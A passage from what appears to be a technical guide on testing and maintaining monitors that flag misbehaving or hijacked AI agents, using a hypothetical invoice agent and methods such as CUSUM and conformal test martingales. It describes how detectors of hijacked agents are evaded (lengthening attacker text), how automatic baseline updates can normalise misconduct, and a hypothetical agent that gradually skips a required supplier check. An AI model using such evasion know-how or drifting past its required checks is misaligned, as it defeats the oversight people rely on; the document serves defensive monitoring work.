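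Researchers often leave something other than a type of mistake out of the training data. When Liu and colleagues trained *TrajAD* without simulated physical tasks, it still detected mistakes in those tasks, with an F1 less than one point lower than when they were included. But the training data still contained every category of mistake, planted in other tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the detector can cope with a new type of work, but it didn't test whether the detector can recognise a new type of mistake.

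### Replaying past incidents

Real incidents make more realistic tests than planted ones. Suppose the invoice agent's company discovers that a payroll theft happened on 3 March. The builders can reconstruct the monitor as it was on 2 March, with only the reference data and rules that existed then, and run the sessions from the following days through it. They should record when the first alarm would have gone off, whether the file had already left the company by then, and how many other alarms were waiting for review that day. If they have changed the monitor since the theft, they should test both versions, since the new one may succeed only because of what they learned from the incident.

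Running an old record through a monitor tests it on exactly what happened, but cannot show what the agent would have done if an alarm had stopped it. Running the agent again, as OpenAI did with its long-horizon model, can show that, but the agent may not misbehave the second time.

### Why artificial violations are easy to catch

A planted violation may differ from a normal session both because it breaks a rule and because of how it was planted. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide*, a simple classifier using only words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. The language model that generated the collection had used different templates for different categories. For example, the string "2026" occurred in 74% of the harmless training sessions but only 5% of the hijacked ones. Similarly, in AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs by real language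 models, five fixed phrases used in the attacks were enough to identify almost every hijacked run.

Such clues disappear outside the test, and an attacker can remove some of them. Several AgentDrift detectors relied on the length of tool results, which tended to be shorter in hijacked sessions. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's text cut the detection rate from 77% to 3% for one detector and from 68% to zero for another. The experiment measured only the detectors' scores, so we don't know whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent.

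Johnston and colleagues had the same problem with their quirky models. When they replaced the single telltale name with a varied set of names, on nearly every task the Mahalanobis distance did no better, and often did much worse.

The invoice agent's builders can look for these clues by training a simple word-based classifier to separate planted sessions from real ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the monitor may be using the same clues. They can also put some harmless sessions through the planting process. For example, if a language model rewrites 20 sessions to include a forbidden payment, it should rewrite another 20 to include an unusual but permitted one. A monitor that reacts to the rewriting itself will raise false alarms on the second group.

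### Results outside the test set

Several recent experiments measure how much performance drops when the test data come from a different source than the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 collections of prompts to train and test classifiers that recognise malicious prompts from language models' activations. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the AUROC for one model was 0.996. When Fomin tested on each collection after training on the others, it was 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

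The makeup of the collections explains part of this. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the right answer by recognising the source. Another classifier could identify a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. But accuracy still dropped by about 12.5 points in the collections that mixed both kinds. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, did not close the gap.

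Agent monitors can fail more completely. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than chance. The same designs reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo was not too hard for them. The two datasets differ in so many ways that the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure.

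Meta's AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either collection, did much better. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930, though Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate it, so that score may be too high. With the same language model and its standard settings, it caught 90% of hijacked runs but also flagged 17% of harmless ones. At the same rate, it would raise about 865 false alarms a day on the invoice agent.

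New tools can make detection worse even within one collection. Hiding all the tool names from a neural network that read tool calls in order lowered its AUROC from 0.936 to 0.674 and raised its false alarm rate from 4.5% to 74%. A simpler detector that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830, and it overtook the network when roughly half of the tool calls used unfamiliar tools. Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training taught the network to work without them. Its AUROC with every name hidden was then 0.794, and its false alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

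### Noticing a change with CUSUM

A test covers the agent only as it was on the day of the test. The company can watch for later drift by tracking the number of alarms. On an average day, the invoice agent's monitor raises 25 false alarms, or one for every 200 sessions. Suppose an update to the agent raises the number of false alarms to 100 a day, or four for every 200 sessions. Reviewing them would take more than 33 hours of work a day, so the company would want to notice the increase before the queue builds up.

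The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small pieces of evidence for a change. After each batch of 200 sessions, the monitor's software updates a running total:

*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *k*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of alarms in batch *i*, and *k* is an allowance that the software subtracts for each batch. The software issues a warning when *C* reaches a limit *h*. *C* can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later rise.

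The values of *k* and *h* come from comparing the two rates. If alarms occur independently, *x* alarms in a batch are 4ˣ/e³ times as likely at a rate of four per batch as at a rate of one. This ratio exceeds 1 when *x* exceeds 3/ln 4, or 2.16, so the allowance *k* is 2.16. Each additional unit of *C* makes the evidence for the higher rate four times as strong. With *h* = 7, the average wait for a false warning is at least 4⁷ = 16,384 batches, or about 655 days.

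| Batch | Alarms | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 0 |
| Before the update | 2 | 0 |
| Before the update | 1 | 0 |
| First after the update | 3 | 0.84 |
| Second | 5 | 3.68 |
| Third | 4 | 5.52 |
| Fourth | 4 | 7.36 (warning) |

The warning arrives after 800 sessions, which is less than four hours if invoices come in evenly. Anyone who read the day's total would have noticed the rise by evening. The method is more useful for small changes, but it has to be tuned to their size. A rise from 25 to 40 alarms a day is only 1.6 per batch, which is less than the allowance, so this version could miss it for a long time. A second running total that adds each day's count and subtracts 32 would usually reach a limit of 15 in about three days, with false warnings at least three years apart on average.

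The company should also watch for falls in the number of alarms. If alarms drop from 25 a day to three, the agent may have become more predictable, or the software may have stopped recording half of the agent's tool calls.

### Betting against exchangeability

CUSUM as described here assumes that the normal rate is 25 a day. We saw earlier that, with 1,999 calibration sessions, the true average could be anywhere from 12 to 43. A company whose average was 43 would get frequent warnings even if nothing had changed. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes that, in general, CUSUM needs strong assumptions about the data both before and after a change.

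Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Retrain or not retrain* by testing exchangeability itself. Their method gives each new session a conformal p-value by comparing it with all the sessions so far, breaking ties at random. If old and new sessions are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The builders then place imaginary bets against exchangeability. They start with €1 and multiply their capital after each session by *f*(*p*), where *f* is any betting rule whose average over all values of *p* is 1. If nothing has changed, this is a fair game, like the earlier bet on warning signs, and the chance of ever reaching €100 is at most 1%. The method is called a conformal test martingale because a gambler's capital in a fair game is a martingale.

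To detect the update to the invoice agent, the builders could bet that p-values of 0.005 or less will become four times as common. Each such p-value multiplies their capital by 4, and any other multiplies it by 0.985. If the agent's behaviour hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 0.005 × 4 + 0.995 × 0.985 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. If they start on the day of the update, with a long record of earlier sessions for comparison, they can expect to reach €100 after roughly 360 sessions.

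If they start too early, however, they lose nearly everything before the change arrives. One ordinary day of 5,000 sessions would typically reduce €1 to about €10⁻¹⁸. Vovk and colleagues solve this by combining the bet with CUSUM. The software tracks

γₙ = *f*(*p*ₙ) × max(γₙ₋₁, 1)

so the builders in effect start again with €1 whenever they have lost money. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the same kind of running total as before. The promise also becomes weaker. False warnings will happen eventually, but the average wait for one is at least as many sessions as the limit on γ.

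Vovk and colleagues tested the method on a model trained to predict the quality of white wines, then gave it red ones. With one type of model, a typical run raised an alarm after 55 red wines. The fastest alarm, after 29, came from a score that measured only how much a wine's chemistry differed from that of the training wines, not whether the predictions were right. A fast alarm is not always useful, since a model that still predicts well does not need retraining. The invoice agent's builders must similarly choose between a score that reacts to any new work and one that reacts to more suspicious work.

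Exchangeability can also fail for routine reasons, such as the rush at the end of each month. Vovk and colleagues suggest grouping new observations into batches and shuffling each batch before testing it. For the invoice agent, a batch would have to cover a full month to hide the monthly cycle, so the company would learn of a real change weeks late.

In some of the wine experiments, the capital grew quickly after the switch to red wine and then stopped growing, because the red wines had joined the comparison data and later ones no longer looked strange. A monitor that updates itself can stop detecting misconduct in the same way.

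### Whether to update the monitor

The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of behaviour data before relying on a monitor, then updating the baseline weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It warns that without these updates, the monitor will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

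That warning is fair, but automatic updates have a drawback that the guidance does not discuss. Suppose the invoice agent's monitor resets its threshold every day, using the latest 10,000 sessions. The agent starts skipping the supplier check in five sessions a day, and the number doubles each week. These sessions all get the monitor's highest score, so at first each one raises an alarm. In the fourth week there are 40 a day, or 0.8% of all sessions. Their p-value rises to about 0.008, above the alarm level of 0.005, so none of them raises an alarm. Reviewers saw about 245 of these sessions in the first three weeks. If the reviewers let those sessions pass because no written rule mentioned the check, they will get no further alarms as the agent skips it more often.

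The daily number of alarms gives no early warning, because it stays near 25 for the first three weeks while the habit spreads. In the fourth week it falls to zero. By then the p-values of sessions with the habit are too high to raise an alarm, and every other session scores lower and so has an even higher p-value. A company that watches for drops in the number of alarms would notice this, but others might take it for good news.

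| Policy | After a legitimate change | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference set | False alarms rise and stay high | Reviewers stop taking alarms seriously |
| Automatic updates | False alarms soon return to the usual level | Misconduct becomes part of what counts as normal |
| Reviewed additions | False alarms fall as reviewers approve new kinds of work | Reviewers approve something they have not understood |
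| Recalibration at each change of model, tool or prompt | False alarms stay high until recalibration is complete | Nobody recorded the change, or behaviour drifts between changes |

The builders can add the 25 false alarms that reviewers clear each day to the reference data, so that the monitor treats such work as normal. They should not add them to the calibration data, because these sessions all scored unusually high and don't represent ordinary sessions. After 20 days, the calibration set would contain 500 of them, and the threshold would rise so far that the monitor would raise fewer than one false alarm a day and miss many more violations. The builders should instead calibrate on a fresh random sample, after checking its highest-scoring sessions for violations.

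Recalibrating at each change suits agents because their behaviour often shifts suddenly, when someone replaces the language model, adds a tool or edits the prompt (the model's standing instructions). The company can run the new version in a test environment first and repeat the planted violations there. Once the agent is live, collecting 1,999 new calibration sessions takes about ten hours. If the old threshold raises 100 alarms a day during that time, reviewers will have about 40 to read, and they should read all of them before accepting the new sessions as normal. A monitor that uses activations also needs new reference data when the language model changes, because different models produce different activations.

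The company has to know that a change has happened, but a provider may alter a rented model without notice. Vovk and colleagues suggest either retraining on fixed dates, and earlier only on strong evidence, or using the evidence to set every retraining date. The second option is hard to plan for. With a target of one retraining per million sessions, or 200 days for the invoice agent, chance alone would trigger retraining before day 64 a quarter of the time and after day 312 another quarter of the time.

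For the invoice agent, I would recalibrate at every recorded change, allow only reviewed additions in between, and use CUSUM to catch unrecorded changes. I would also keep the original monitor and run it on a random sample of sessions every few months, without sending its alarms to the reviewers. If it flagged 0.5% of sessions when it was new and flags 6% now, someone should be able to identify the approved changes that explain the increase. In the example of the skipped supplier check, nobody could do this because nobody had approved skipping it.
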